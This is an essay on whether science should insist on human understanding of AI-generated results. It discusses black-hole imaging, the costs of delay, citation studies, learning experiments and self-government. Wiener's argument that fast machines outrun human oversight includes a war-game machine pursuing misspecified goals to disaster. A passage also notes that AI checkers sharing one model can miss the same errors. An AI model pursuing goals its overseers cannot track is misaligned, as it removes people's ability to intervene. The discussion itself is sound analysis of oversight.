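Oh and Jin accept reliabilism for predictions. They also allow explanations to suggest hypotheses, as long as something outside the model supports them, such as an established theory, evidence from a system whose workings are already known, or an experiment. The neuroscientist could suppress activity in the region and see whether the symptoms change. Oh and Jin admit that careful scientists already look for such evidence before they publish, but they argue against the hope that better models and explanation methods will one day make it unnecessary. They do not say how much outside support is enough.

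### Whether black-hole imaging should insist on interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that, at least in many settings, scientists should avoid opaque models and build interpretable ones, which people can follow from the start. An explanation made afterwards shows one way an opaque model might work, which may not be how it does work. She says interpretable models can usually be about as accurate, with some extra work.

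The Event Horizon Telescope photographs black holes by linking radio dishes around the world. The dishes collect only a small sample of the signal, so an algorithm has to fill the gaps, and very different images fit the same data. The collaboration therefore trusts a feature if several independent algorithms produce it. The algorithms all produced the ring around the black hole M87\*, but the positions of bright spots on it depended on the algorithm, so the astronomers treated the spots as artefacts. The work is slow, and the collaboration did not publish an image from its 2018 observations of M87\* until 2024, but neural networks could speed it up.

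*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* concludes that astronomers do not need interpretable models if certain conditions are met. The training data must cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and astronomers must keep track of the biases their choices introduce. They must also have tested the method in an area that other methods have already explored, and use it only there unless its results beyond that area agree with those of independent methods.

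A search for asteroids in Hubble Space Telescope images met these conditions. Researchers trained a network on 1,488 asteroid trails that volunteers had marked. The network flagged 2,487 more possible trails, of which scientists confirmed 1,701. Nearly a third went unconfirmed, but this did little harm because people looked at every one. In cosmology, a network failed the condition on training data. It could estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within 10 per cent from a single galaxy, but it could not do this at all for galaxies from a different simulation program.

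The sharper image of M87\* that researchers made with a method called PRIMO is an example of what the conditions exclude. PRIMO fills gaps in the observations with patterns learned from 30,720 simulated pictures of black holes, and the resulting image is about twice as sharp as the original. No telescope has seen M87\* in such detail, and independent methods can't easily confirm it, because the black hole mass used to set up PRIMO came partly from the same observations. Biologists who believed in mesosomes had also treated techniques that shared a step as independent. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* advises against trusting the extra detail, but accepts a version that PRIMO's developers blurred to the telescope's real resolution.

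PRIMO's algorithm is fairly transparent and does not use a neural network. Its weakness comes from the simulations it was trained on, which physicists wrote. For Sagittarius A\*, astronomers compared simulations of this type with eleven observed properties. Six simulations passed at first, but each failed at least one test when the researchers ran it for longer. Nobody knows whether the cause is the physics, the numerical methods or one of the measurements. An imaging method trained on these simulations could be fully interpretable and still reproduce their errors.

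Rudin could answer that an interpretable model would make a suspected error easier to find, and the conditions for using opaque models don't show otherwise. The case against insisting on interpretability is mainly practical. Interpretable models take a lot of specialist work, the backlog is long, and an error in the image of a distant black hole is unlikely to hurt anyone, whereas one in a medical scan might. Astronomers can treat PRIMO's extra detail as a tentative prediction of what a larger array of telescopes will see.

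## The argument that requiring understanding slows science

Astronomers lose little if they treat PRIMO's extra detail as tentative for another ten years. Patients may lose a great deal if doctors treat a working drug the same way. The case against the comprehension requirement starts from this cost of waiting, and one can set it out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. Tools produce correct results faster than humans can explain them.
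2. The comprehension requirement holds science to the slower rate.
3. Scientists can check a result without being able to explain it.
4. Delay has real costs.
5. So the requirement slows science at a real cost.

The argument applies differently to three forms of the requirement. The strictest forbids scientists to accept unexplained results. A more lenient form allows them to accept such results but not to use them. The mildest requires only that someone look for an explanation later.

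### Results that arrive faster than explanations

In February 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth described how Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a combinatorics problem that he had been working on for several weeks. The model took a few hours and about thirty attempts. Jeannot thinks AI systems can work this fast because they can explore many hypotheses in parallel. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in one day, and Moshkovitz needed weeks to work out the main idea of one of them.

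Sceptics answer that more output need not mean more correct results. Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University's medical school wrote in a Newsday opinion piece that autonomous AI tools generate large amounts of low-quality or irrelevant output and leave humans to find what is valuable. In their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor report that machine learning had led to errors in over 600 papers across 30 fields even before generative AI. They also cite a review of more than 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI, none of which produced a clinically useful tool.

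So a fair comparison is between how fast people explain results and how fast they check them. In mathematics, a computer can check a long proof far sooner than anyone can understand it. A clinical trial takes years, and pharmacologists may work out the drug's mechanism in the meantime. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman is sceptical of the whole promise that AI will speed up science. He compares it with the productivity paradox, the long delay before the effects of computers showed up in productivity statistics.

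AI may also speed up explanation. Moshkovitz had help from GPT-6 Astra, and specialists had written a clear account of the Aaronson–Ambainis proof before its announcement. But people still have to understand the explanation, and AI doesn't make them read faster. Jeannot also warns that institutions may train fewer PhD students if an AI system can do in hours what takes a student three years, which could leave fewer people to read the explanations. The first premise is therefore well supported in mathematics and much less certain in medicine.

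### An illustration: 100 checked results a year

Suppose that a tool yields 100 checked results a year and people explain 10 of them. The numbers are invented, but they show what each form of the requirement would hold back. After five years the stock of results would be:

| Rule | Accepted | Usable | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 500 | 500 | 50 |
| Mildest form | 500 | 500 | 50 |
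| Lenient version | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| Strictest form | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The strictest and the lenient versions of the requirement both leave people with a tenth of the usable results. Even if the tool then stopped producing results, people would need another 45 years to explain the other 450.

The last column is the same in every row because forbidding people to use a result does not help explain it. A defender of the requirement can reply that people would try harder to explain results if they could not use them otherwise. But even if they explained 20 a year, they would have only 100 usable results after five years, a fifth of 500. To close the gap, the requirement would have to make them explain results ten times as fast.

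The mildest form of the requirement doesn't withhold any results, but it takes up researchers' time. If some of the people who run the tool explained its results instead, yearly output might fall from 100 results to 80 while the number explained rose from 10 to 30. After five years, people would have 400 usable results and understand 150 of them, instead of having 500 and understanding 50. Which outcome is better depends on how much understanding is worth.

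Counting results this way ignores that some results lead to others. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives the example of the equations of electromagnetism, which implied waves that nobody had yet detected. These waves became the basis for radio. A system trained on electromagnetic measurements might have predicted those measurements perfectly without leading anyone to radio.

If every explained result led to nine more usable ones, 50 explained results would yield 500 usable results in total. However, people would get those extra results without the requirement too, since they would explain the same 50. The radio example is a good reason to seek explanations, but it is a reason to withhold unexplained results only if having them makes people less likely to look for explanations.

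### Checking without explaining

An ice bath, a proof checker and the CASP competition all let scientists check results they cannot explain. A good enough check undermines the strictest form of the requirement. A defender of the lenient version can agree that a check is enough to accept a result, since she objects only to acting on it.

Her best reason is that a check covers only certain conditions, as the version of FourCastNet that missed Hurricane Lee showed. Critics of the requirement can accept this, treat the remaining risk as a probability, and weigh it against the benefit of using the result early.

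### A second illustration: using a result early

Suppose that people can use a result now or wait T years for an explanation. If the result is right, early use is worth b a year. If it is wrong, early use costs L, and the probability of this is e. The expected benefit is (1 − e)bT and the expected loss is eL, so early use pays when

(1 − e)bT > eL

or, solved for e,

e < bT / (bT + L)

With b = 10, T = 8 and L = 400, this gives

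e < 80 / 480 = 1/6

If the result has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the expected benefit is 72 and the expected loss is 40, so people should use it. At 20 per cent, the expected benefit is 64 and the expected loss is 80, so they should wait.

The longer a result would take to explain, the stronger the case for using it before it is explained. If the explanation were one year away, early use would be worthwhile only if e, the chance that the result is wrong, were below 2.4 per cent. If the explanation were forty years away, even a result with a 49 per cent chance of being wrong would be worth using.

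A larger possible loss has the opposite effect. If L is 4,000 instead of 400, e must be below about 2 per cent. By the calculation used earlier for AI models, scientists need about 150 tests in a row without an error to show this, compared with 17 for a limit of one in six.

The calculation overstates the benefit of waiting in one respect, because it assumes that an explanation would reveal any error. Knowing that X-rays were very short waves did not reveal that they caused burns. In other respects the calculation favours early use. It uses an average, which does not show that the people who bear the loss may not be those who benefit. For a result unlike anything scientists have tested before, e is little more than a guess, which is not good enough if the loss could be catastrophic and irreversible.

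Within these limits, the calculation counts against the lenient version as a general rule. Someone who bans all practical use of unexplained results treats a well-tested drug for an otherwise untreatable disease the same way as an untested change to a power grid.

### When unexplained results rest on one another

The risk grows when scientists build on results they cannot explain. Suppose that ten such results each have a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of one another, and that each depends on the one before. The probability that all ten are right is

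0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.817

so there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one is wrong. If a single error ruins the final conclusion, that conclusion has passed the limit of one in six from the previous example, although each step on its own was well below it. A chain of nine would have stayed just within the limit, at 16.6 per cent.

The example suggests that the number of layers matters more than whether relying on another scientist's unexplained result counts as practical use. The risk of relying on one such result is small, but a field that does so ten times in succession may take on a large risk without anyone noticing.

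The figure of 2 per cent also depends on how well scientists have checked each result. Jeannot points out that science corrects itself only if those who check results are largely independent of those who produce them. In an automated laboratory, the AI agents that propose hypotheses and those that validate them may share an underlying model and its blind spots. Suppose that a tool produces 1,000 results and 100 are wrong. An independent checker that catches 80 of the errors leaves 20 among the 920 results that pass, or about 2 per cent. A checker that shares the tool's blind spots might catch only 20, leaving 80 errors among 980 results, or about 8 per cent. A chain of ten such results would more likely than not contain an error.

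Jeannot adds that developers may train the next generation of models on the flawed results. An error in one paper would then influence later hypotheses.

Critics of the comprehension requirement can answer that scientists need better checks here, which need not involve explanations. If an experimenter tests the tenth result directly against nature, the reliability of the first nine matters much less. In mathematics, a proof assistant can check a theorem together with everything it depends on, so errors in the reasoning do not accumulate. These answers are good where such checks are possible. But somebody has to know that the checks are independent, which, as with Hacking's microscopes, requires some understanding of how the tools work.

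### Anaesthesia and lithium

Medicine provides the clearest examples of the harm that waiting for understanding can do. Heidari and Mohseni mention general anaesthesia and lithium, which doctors adopted without fully understanding how they worked.

William Morton publicly demonstrated ether anaesthesia in Boston in 1846. According to Heidari and Mohseni, doctors then used general anaesthesia for more than a century without completely understanding how it works. If they had waited until they did, surgeons would have kept operating on conscious patients until at least the late 1940s. Doctors could check the main effect without a theory, because anyone in the room could see whether the patient felt the knife.

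The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that lithium calmed patients with mania. Psychiatrists still prescribe it for bipolar disorder, although researchers do not fully understand how it works. Under the lenient version of the requirement, people with the disorder would still be waiting for lithium 77 years later, without knowing when they could have it.

Both treatments can kill at too high a dose, so doctors had to learn how much to give and which warning signs to look for before they could use them safely. They could learn this by observing patients. With lithium, they measure its concentration in the blood. It would be reasonable to require this kind of knowledge before allowing practical use, but that would be a requirement to test the treatments rather than to understand how they work.

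Heidari and Mohseni chose these two cases because the treatments worked, so the cases do not show how often such treatments succeed. Doctors have also given patients many remedies that did nothing or did harm. Requiring an explanation would not reliably have kept these out. For centuries doctors bled their patients, and they explained the practice with the theory of the four humours. Clinical trials are a better safeguard because they show whether patients recover, whatever the doctor believes about the cause.

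Hosseini questions how much harm delay does, for a different reason. People often say that autonomous AI is needed to speed up work on urgent problems such as climate change. He replies that we already have enough data and action plans but lack policy and conservation. He is right where the missing step is political, but his argument doesn't apply to people whose disease has no treatment.

### The opportunity-cost objection and four replies

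Heidari and Mohseni consider a version of the whole argument as an objection to their own view. If AI-driven science could cure a disease years sooner, insisting on human-led research would cost lives. The value of understanding might be a reason for individuals to do science, but it would not be a reason for funders to pay for slower science. They give four replies:

- Their framework governs only which findings enter the scientific record as understood, so patients would not have to wait for an explanation of the cure.
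- Using what nobody understands has a cost of its own, because people become less able to anticipate, contest and correct the consequences.
- In the extreme case, humanity's survival depends on keeping the ability to rebuild, revise or replace the systems it relies on.
- In extreme emergencies speed may come first, even in how scientists do the research, under conditions that Heidari and Mohseni spell out.

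The first reply answers the concern about most of the lives at stake, but only by giving up the strictest and lenient versions of the requirement and keeping the mildest. A critic who cares only about getting cures to patients would have little objection to that version.

The second and third replies support keeping some people who understand the systems everyone depends on, but they give weaker support for requiring an explanation of every useful result. If one drug among many is unexplained, doctors can stop prescribing it when something goes wrong. The danger is greater when a whole society depends on one system that nobody could repair.

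None of the replies fully answers the complaint about slower research. Heidari and Mohseni also want early-career researchers to carry out their methods without AI until they are competent, and they want a named human reviewer to understand the central argument of every paper. Both rules would slow the research itself, well before anyone decides whether to use its results. The exception for emergencies covers few such cases. Heidari and Mohseni concede that resources spent on understanding results that already work are still not available for finding new ones, but they think understanding is worth that loss.

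### Whether more results mean more progress

So far the argument has measured the speed of science by the number of correct results, but philosophers disagree about whether that is the right measure. In *What is Scientific Progress?*, Bird (2007) argues that scientific progress is precisely the accumulation of scientific knowledge. On this view, every new piece of knowledge is progress, even if no one can explain it.

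Even Bird's view requires people to believe a result before it counts as knowledge. As *The Noetic Approach* notes, philosophers generally hold that knowledge has to be true, believed and justified. A theorem that Lean has certified meets these conditions once mathematicians have heard of it and believe it, but a file that nobody has opened doesn't, even if it is correct.

In *Scientific Progress*, Dellsén proposes that science makes progress precisely when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more aspects of the world than before. He argues that knowledge can accumulate without an increase in understanding, and that this is not progress. Heidari and Mohseni adopt this view and count a verified result that nobody understands as only "potential" progress until people can explain, criticise and build on it.

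But Dellsén's own standard is less strict than theirs, because he counts successful prediction as partial understanding. Someone who can tell from a variety of barometer readings how the weather will change has some understanding of the weather, even if she cannot say why it changes. A single correct forecast would not be enough. By this standard, a forecaster who has learned how a neural network's outputs relate to the weather that follows might also partly understand the weather, though this is unclear because the network produces the forecast directly and leaves her much less to grasp than a barometer does.

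Dellsén also distinguishes progress from what merely promotes it, such as more funding, better technology or a good hunch. He calls promoting progress "almost as valuable as progress itself". Unexplained results could promote progress by showing scientists where to look. Seungbae Park, however, holds that achieving the means to increase knowledge can already be progress. Dellsén (2018) disputes this in *Scientific Progress, Understanding, and Knowledge*. In *What scientific progress is not*, Rowbottom (2010) argues against Bird that unjustified beliefs can be progressive and that false ones can promote progress. Laplace's theory of caloric is a plausible example of the latter, since it was false but led him to recommend the air thermometer.

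The choice between Bird and Dellsén matters less to the comprehension requirement than one might expect. In the example with 100 results a year, Bird would count up to 500 as progress after five years, and Dellsén would count the 50 explained ones and perhaps some of the rest. A rule against using the other 450 would not by itself increase either number. To defend such a rule on Dellsén's view, one has to show that having many unexplained results leaves people understanding less than they otherwise would. Some evidence about AI and the research literature is relevant to this.

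### Evidence from 41.3 million papers

The largest study so far, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, Nature, 2026), examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. To find the papers that had used AI, the researchers trained a language model to recognise them from their titles and abstracts, and human experts confirmed on a sample that it did this well. The model identified 310,957 papers, less than 1 per cent of the total.

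Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who did not and received 4.84 times more citations. Junior researchers who used it first led a project after 7.33 years on average, compared with 8.70 years for the others.

To find out how much ground the papers covered, Hao and colleagues turned each one into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, in which papers on similar topics lie close together. For a sample of papers at positions p₁ to pₙ, with their average position at c, they defined

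knowledge extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

which is the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. The median extent was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers than for others. This measure depends on a single distant paper in each sample, but a second measure, which reflects how evenly the papers are spread, also showed that AI papers were more concentrated.

Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same earlier work cited one another 22 per cent less when that work had used AI. They call the result "lonely crowds", in which many people work on the same popular topic without taking much notice of one another. The concentration is most likely due to the availability of data, since AI papers cluster in areas where data are plentiful, while a topic's popularity and funding made almost no difference.

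These findings are a reason not to equate more papers with broader science, but Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish that AI caused the differences. The advantage in output and citations did remain when they compared scientists with similar early careers. They found the smaller extent by comparing AI papers with other papers, so it does not show that science as a whole has become narrower.

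The study also did not measure understanding. Principal component analysis, one of the most common AI methods in the papers, is a standard statistical technique that a student can learn to do by hand on a small table. Requiring comprehension would not stop researchers from crowding into data-rich topics with methods they understand. Funders could do more to reduce that crowding by paying for data on neglected questions.

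### Narayanan and Kapoor on production and progress

Narayanan and Kapoor give a more direct argument that AI could slow science. They start from what they call the production-progress paradox. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, yet by the available measures progress stayed constant or slowed. In one survey, scientists rated Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s and the 1980s as about equally important. The prize has also been going to older discoveries. In 1970, 90 per cent of the winning discoveries had been published in the previous 20 years, but by 2015 only 50 per cent had.

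They admit that all such measures are flawed. Prize committees may now take longer to recognise discoveries, and one measure of how "disruptive" papers are does not count AlphaFold as disruptive. The evidence that science has slowed relative to the number of papers and researchers is better than the evidence that it has slowed overall.

One possible explanation is that scientists have limited attention. When too many papers appear, readers fall back on already famous ones, and new ideas are less likely to be noticed. Universities make this worse by rewarding researchers for publishing often. Narayanan and Kapoor compare using AI to produce more papers to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the traffic jam.

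If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that human attention already sets the pace of science, a comprehension requirement might not slow it at all. The requirement might even help by keeping out papers that nobody can explain, though journals could reduce the number of papers more simply by limiting how many each author may submit. Some results are also useful whether or not other scientists have time to think about them, as when a drug helps a patient. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that in fields such as weather forecasting and materials synthesis, the goal may be a practical outcome rather than understanding.

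The other main worry in *Why an overreliance on AI-driven modelling is bad for science* (2025), a comment in Nature, is that accurate predictions can prolong the life of a wrong theory. It gives the analogy of Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy, to which astronomers added another small circle, called an epicycle, whenever it disagreed with an observation. The rival Sun-centred theory was about as accurate, and it won because it was much simpler. Scientists who are content with AI's predictions may likewise see no need for a better theory.

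The analogy shows why prediction alone is not enough for science. It gives less support to the comprehension requirement, because the old astronomers believed they could explain why the planets moved as they did. An editor who demanded an explanation would have accepted their theory, as well as N-rays.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay was reposted, objected that it discusses AI resembling the language models of July 2025, while AI company leaders were talking about very different future systems. Some of those systems have since arrived. The errors Narayanan and Kapoor described are less of a problem in a proof that Lean has checked, but limited attention has become a bigger problem because the same systems can release hundreds of proofs in a day.

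Narayanan and Kapoor advise developers to build tools that find errors in scientific code or help people understand results, instead of tools that increase output. In the example with 100 results a year, such tools would let people explain more than ten, and nobody would have to withhold the rest.

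## The arguments for requiring human understanding

Better explanatory tools would make results easier to understand, but someone who thinks a correct answer is enough may still see no reason to make the effort. Defenders of human understanding say that people need it to control their machines, to notice when a result stops holding, and to govern themselves, and that it is worth having for its own sake. Each argument can fail without the others failing, and they support different forms of the comprehension requirement.

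### Control and understanding that comes too late

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), gave a lecture on learning machines in Chicago in December 1959. *Science* published a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Many of its examples come from an IBM program that played checkers (draughts). Like the older chess engines, the program gave points to features of a position, but it also reviewed the record of past games from time to time and changed the points to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

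Wiener accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. He was worried that they would understand it too late. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To prevent a machine from causing a disaster, people have to intervene before the disaster happens.
2. To know when to intervene, they have to understand what the machine is doing.
3. A fast machine can finish its task long before people understand how it is going about it.
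4. So people control such a machine effectively only if their understanding keeps up with its performance.

An off switch doesn't solve this problem, because the operator may not know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand because he can't feel his body's position. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could stop it at any time, but he might go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning he should have stopped it six months earlier.

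Wiener also drew a comparison with slavery, which he thought self-contradictory as well as cruel. A master wants a slave who is intelligent enough to be useful but still obeys. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," Wiener wrote. He thought a clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman must often have controlled his master's actions. The comparison is mostly about who makes the decisions, but it is relevant to understanding because a Roman who could follow the philosopher's reasoning could at least have rejected his advice.

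Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, disagreed with Wiener in Science that September. He claimed that a machine has no will and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). In later comments in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he still wrote of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation" and feared that recent progress in computing would have made the obsession worse.

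Samuel's objection answers the comparison with slavery well, since the philosopher had aims of his own and the checkers program did not. It answers the argument about timing less well, because the bottle factory also has no will and does exactly what its owner told it to do.

A more serious objection is that people can often set limits on a machine without understanding it. The factory owner could install a switch that stops production when the warehouse is full. Wiener's article suggests the reply that somebody has to foresee a harm before they can set a limit to prevent it. He imagined a machine that learned from war games when to launch missiles. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. Nobody could find the mistake by testing the machine in enough real wars, because humanity would probably not survive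 them.

In science, Wiener's argument applies mainly to tools that act. A proof stored on a server does nothing until someone uses it, so mathematicians lose no control by taking ten years to understand it. An automated laboratory that starts each experiment as soon as the last one ends is more like the bottle factory. The argument is a good reason to make such a laboratory wait at certain points until people catch up, but not to reject a theorem. Wiener drew a similar distinction when he wrote that a scientist may believe incomplete knowledge is better than none, but can't assume that it is always better to use new powers sooner.

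### Error correction and the objection that AI could check AI

Even a tool that never acts on its own can give people a result that later fails. Heidari and Mohseni call this the instrumental reason for valuing understanding, and one can set it out as follows:

1. A result holds only under certain conditions.
2. Tests show that it holds under conditions like those of the tests.
3. People who can explain why it holds can often say when it would fail, even under conditions nobody has tested.
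4. So a community that relies on a result needs people who understand it.

The third premise is true of good explanations. Someone who knows that a tropical cyclone gets its energy from warm seawater can predict that it will weaken over land, even if she has never seen one do so. But an explanation can be wrong, and people who believe a wrong one may be more confident than people who have none.

The most obvious objection is that other AI systems could look for the failures. They can read 17 million lines of code without tiring and test a result under thousands of conditions. If they find more errors than people do, insisting on human checkers seems perverse.

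Heidari and Mohseni reply that a check must not rest wholly on the systems it is checking. A weaker checker may be more useful than a stronger one if it makes different mistakes. Suppose that a set of results contains 100 errors and that an AI checker finds 90 of them. A second checker based on the same model also finds 90 per cent of errors when it works alone, but it misses most of the same ones, so it finds only one of the remaining ten. A human expert who finds just half of all errors, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's, would find about five of the ten.

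This reply shows that a check should be independent, but not that a human must do it. Lean's kernel is a program that checks proofs without relying on the AI system that found them. Two models that rival companies trained on different data might also be independent enough. Heidari and Mohseni partly accept this. They require human checks only until people can confirm the reliability and aims of AI systems independently of AI, and they say that the instrumental reason would then carry less weight.

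Still, someone has to decide whether two checkers are independent. If people leave this to a third AI system, they have to ask whether that one is independent too. The chain of checks has to end with something people can judge for themselves, such as a short program or an experiment whose outcome anyone can see. So the error-correction argument strongly supports having people who understand how the checking works, but gives weaker support to having them understand each result.

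People would find AI-generated science difficult to understand if AI systems wrote mainly for one another. The Asimov Press essay *The Legibility Problem* warns that these systems may express their findings in concepts that don't correspond to human ones and in forms that suit other AI systems. Researchers could then know exactly what happens inside a model and still be unable to understand the science it produces.

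### People who only think they understand

Human checkers are useful only if they understand what they are checking, and people are bad at judging whether they do. Much of the recent debate starts from *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, a 2024 article in Nature by the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett. They warned that AI could lead to a phase of science in which "we produce more but understand less".

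They sorted scientists' hopes for AI into four roles. An Oracle reads the literature and suggests hypotheses, a Surrogate produces data in place of experiments or human participants, a Quant analyses data sets too large for people, and an Arbiter reviews papers. In each role, scientists want AI because it seems faster and more objective than they are. Messeri and Crockett argued that this makes them likely to trust it too much and to fall for three illusions:

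- Illusion of explanatory depth: scientists believe that they understand something more deeply than they do. A researcher whose model predicts an outcome with 97 per cent accuracy may think she knows what causes it.
- Illusion of exploratory breadth: scientists believe that they are considering every testable hypothesis, when they are considering only those that AI tools are good at testing.
- Illusion of objectivity: scientists believe that an AI tool has no point of view, or represents all of them, when it reflects its training data and its developers.

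The first illusion has the best experimental support. In one study that Messeri and Crockett cite, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well said they understood it better themselves, although nobody had explained it to them. In other studies, people who looked up explanations on the internet mistook access to information for their own knowledge, and students who answered test questions with AI help overestimated what they knew.

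For the second illusion, Messeri and Crockett relied more on analogy. When online studies became popular in the social sciences, researchers used more questionnaires and fewer measurements of behaviour, because questionnaires are easier to put online. AI could likewise draw scientists towards questions with plenty of numerical data. Messeri and Crockett compared the result to a field planted with a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to one disease. Hao and colleagues later found that papers using AI cover less ground, which fits this prediction, but they did not examine whether scientists noticed the narrowing.

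Messeri and Crockett expected the problem to persist even as AI improves, and perhaps to get worse, since people may trust a more humanlike system more readily. They did not want to ban AI from research. They thought the risk might be low when, for instance, a scientist uses AI to write code she could have written herself.

Their article makes the error-correction argument more urgent but also makes the comprehension requirement harder to apply. If people often can't tell whether they understand a result, an editor has to test the author's understanding rather than ask about it, for example by asking what would happen in a case that the paper doesn't discuss.

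### An experiment on AI help and learning

People can also lose the ability to check a tool's work, or never acquire it. Chirag Shah, who studies information systems at the University of Washington, makes this argument about scientists in a February 2026 editorial, *In Defense of (Human-led) Science*. He says that pilots who rely too much on autopilot become worse at handling emergencies, and that radiologists who depend on AI become worse at spotting abnormalities when it fails. He expects the same of researchers who have never struggled with a failed experiment.

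Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested a related claim in a randomised experiment with 52 programmers. All had used the programming language Python for more than a year, but none had used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Half could use a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions, while the other half worked without AI. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write both a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. They then took a 27-point quiz without AI, with 14 questions on finding errors, reading code and the ideas behind Trio.

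The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, about 15 per cent of the total, though Shen and Tamkin report 17 per cent. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* estimates the averages from their chart at roughly 50 per cent with AI and 65 per cent without. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance in about one in a hundred experiments. The difference was 0.738 standard deviations, so if the scores follow a bell curve, the average programmer without AI did better than about 77 per cent of those who had it.

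The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. All the participants with AI finished the second task, but four of the 26 without it did not.

The largest gap was in questions about finding errors, the skill a person needs most to supervise an AI system. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they made more mistakes and had to fix them alone.

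They also watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Let it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
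| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged 33 per cent, and the twelve in the last three averaged 69 per cent, slightly more than the group without AI. Shen and Tamkin assigned people to have the assistant or not, but the participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able from the start. For that reason, and because the best average comes from only two people, the results don't show that AI does no harm to people who ask for explanations.

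*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares this experiment with others and argues that the effect depends on how people and AI divide the thinking, rather than on the technology itself. It also gives an example of how comparisons without random assignment can mislead. Students did much better on assignments for which they could use AI than in supervised exams without it, but assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to AI.

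In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Sean Goedecke, a software engineer who writes about AI, questioned whether Shen and Tamkin's experiment proves, as people were claiming, that AI makes its users slower and dumber. The experiment covered less than an hour of learning, in programming rather than science, and participants took the quiz immediately afterward. It shows that people can finish a task with AI and learn less from it, but not whether they would catch up later or whether experienced researchers lose skills they already have. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with newer tools that write code without being asked detailed questions, but they did not test this.

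Their pilot studies are also relevant to anyone who wants to forbid AI during training. In the first, 35 per cent of the people supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25 per cent did so despite stricter warnings. For the main experiment, the researchers used a different recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

### Self-government and "After science"

Suppose that AI systems could check one another perfectly and never caused an accident. People might then have no practical need to understand their results. Heidari and Mohseni think that a society would still lose something, because it could no longer properly decide what to do. Their argument runs:

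1. A society governs itself only if its members can question and change the decisions that shape their lives.
2. They cannot contest or correct what they do not understand.
3. So a society that acts on results no human understands does not fully govern itself, even if every result is correct.

A model might recommend where a city should build flood barriers, and the plan might leave one village outside them. If engineers can explain the recommendation, the villagers can hire their own engineer, who may find that the model uses the wrong height for a bridge. Without an explanation, the villagers can only ask how often the model has been right elsewhere.

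Without knowing how the model works, they could still object that the plan is unfair, demand compensation or vote out the council. So the second premise is too strong. People who don't understand the model can't argue about whether its result is right in their own case, but they can still argue about what to do with that result.

In *After science*, a 2025 article in the journal Science, James Evans and Eamon Duede describe how such a society might come about. They see a "curious inversion", in which people's ability to control nature is starting to outrun their understanding of it. In the past, curiosity led people to seek understanding, which often gave them control as well. If AI provides control directly, whole areas of science may yield less understanding, and scientists may lose some of the curiosity that leads them to new questions. This position is compatible with Duede's earlier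 defense of opaque models as a source of ideas, because a tool can be harmless in each study and still change what scientists want to know.

The article opens with a story by Ted Chiang about a journal that has received no original research for 25 years. In Duede's summary, the new era brings a struggle to sustain curiosity and understanding.

Control without understanding is not new, since doctors have long used lithium and anaesthesia without fully understanding how they work. The claim that it will make scientists less curious is a prediction, and some history counts against it. In *Science Needs Scientists*, the physicist Iulia Georgescu describes a 1953 computer experiment at Los Alamos in which Enrico Fermi, John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and Mary Tsingou simulated a chain of masses joined by slightly irregular springs. They expected the energy to end up evenly spread along the chain, but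 it spread out and then came back. Their surprise helped start decades of work on chaos and on solitons, waves that keep their shape as they travel. The unexplained result made physicists more curious, but it surprised them only because they had expected something else. Scientists who have stopped forming their own expectations would have no reason to be surprised.

### Losing understanding as a normal part of science

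Critics point out that scientists have always given up some understanding as their tools improved, and that society has managed well enough. *Scientific slop*, a paper about AI and genetics, notes that modern geneticists don't read the letters of DNA themselves, just as modern astronomers don't grind lenses. Each new instrument took researchers further from what they were studying, and attempts to reverse this rarely succeeded.

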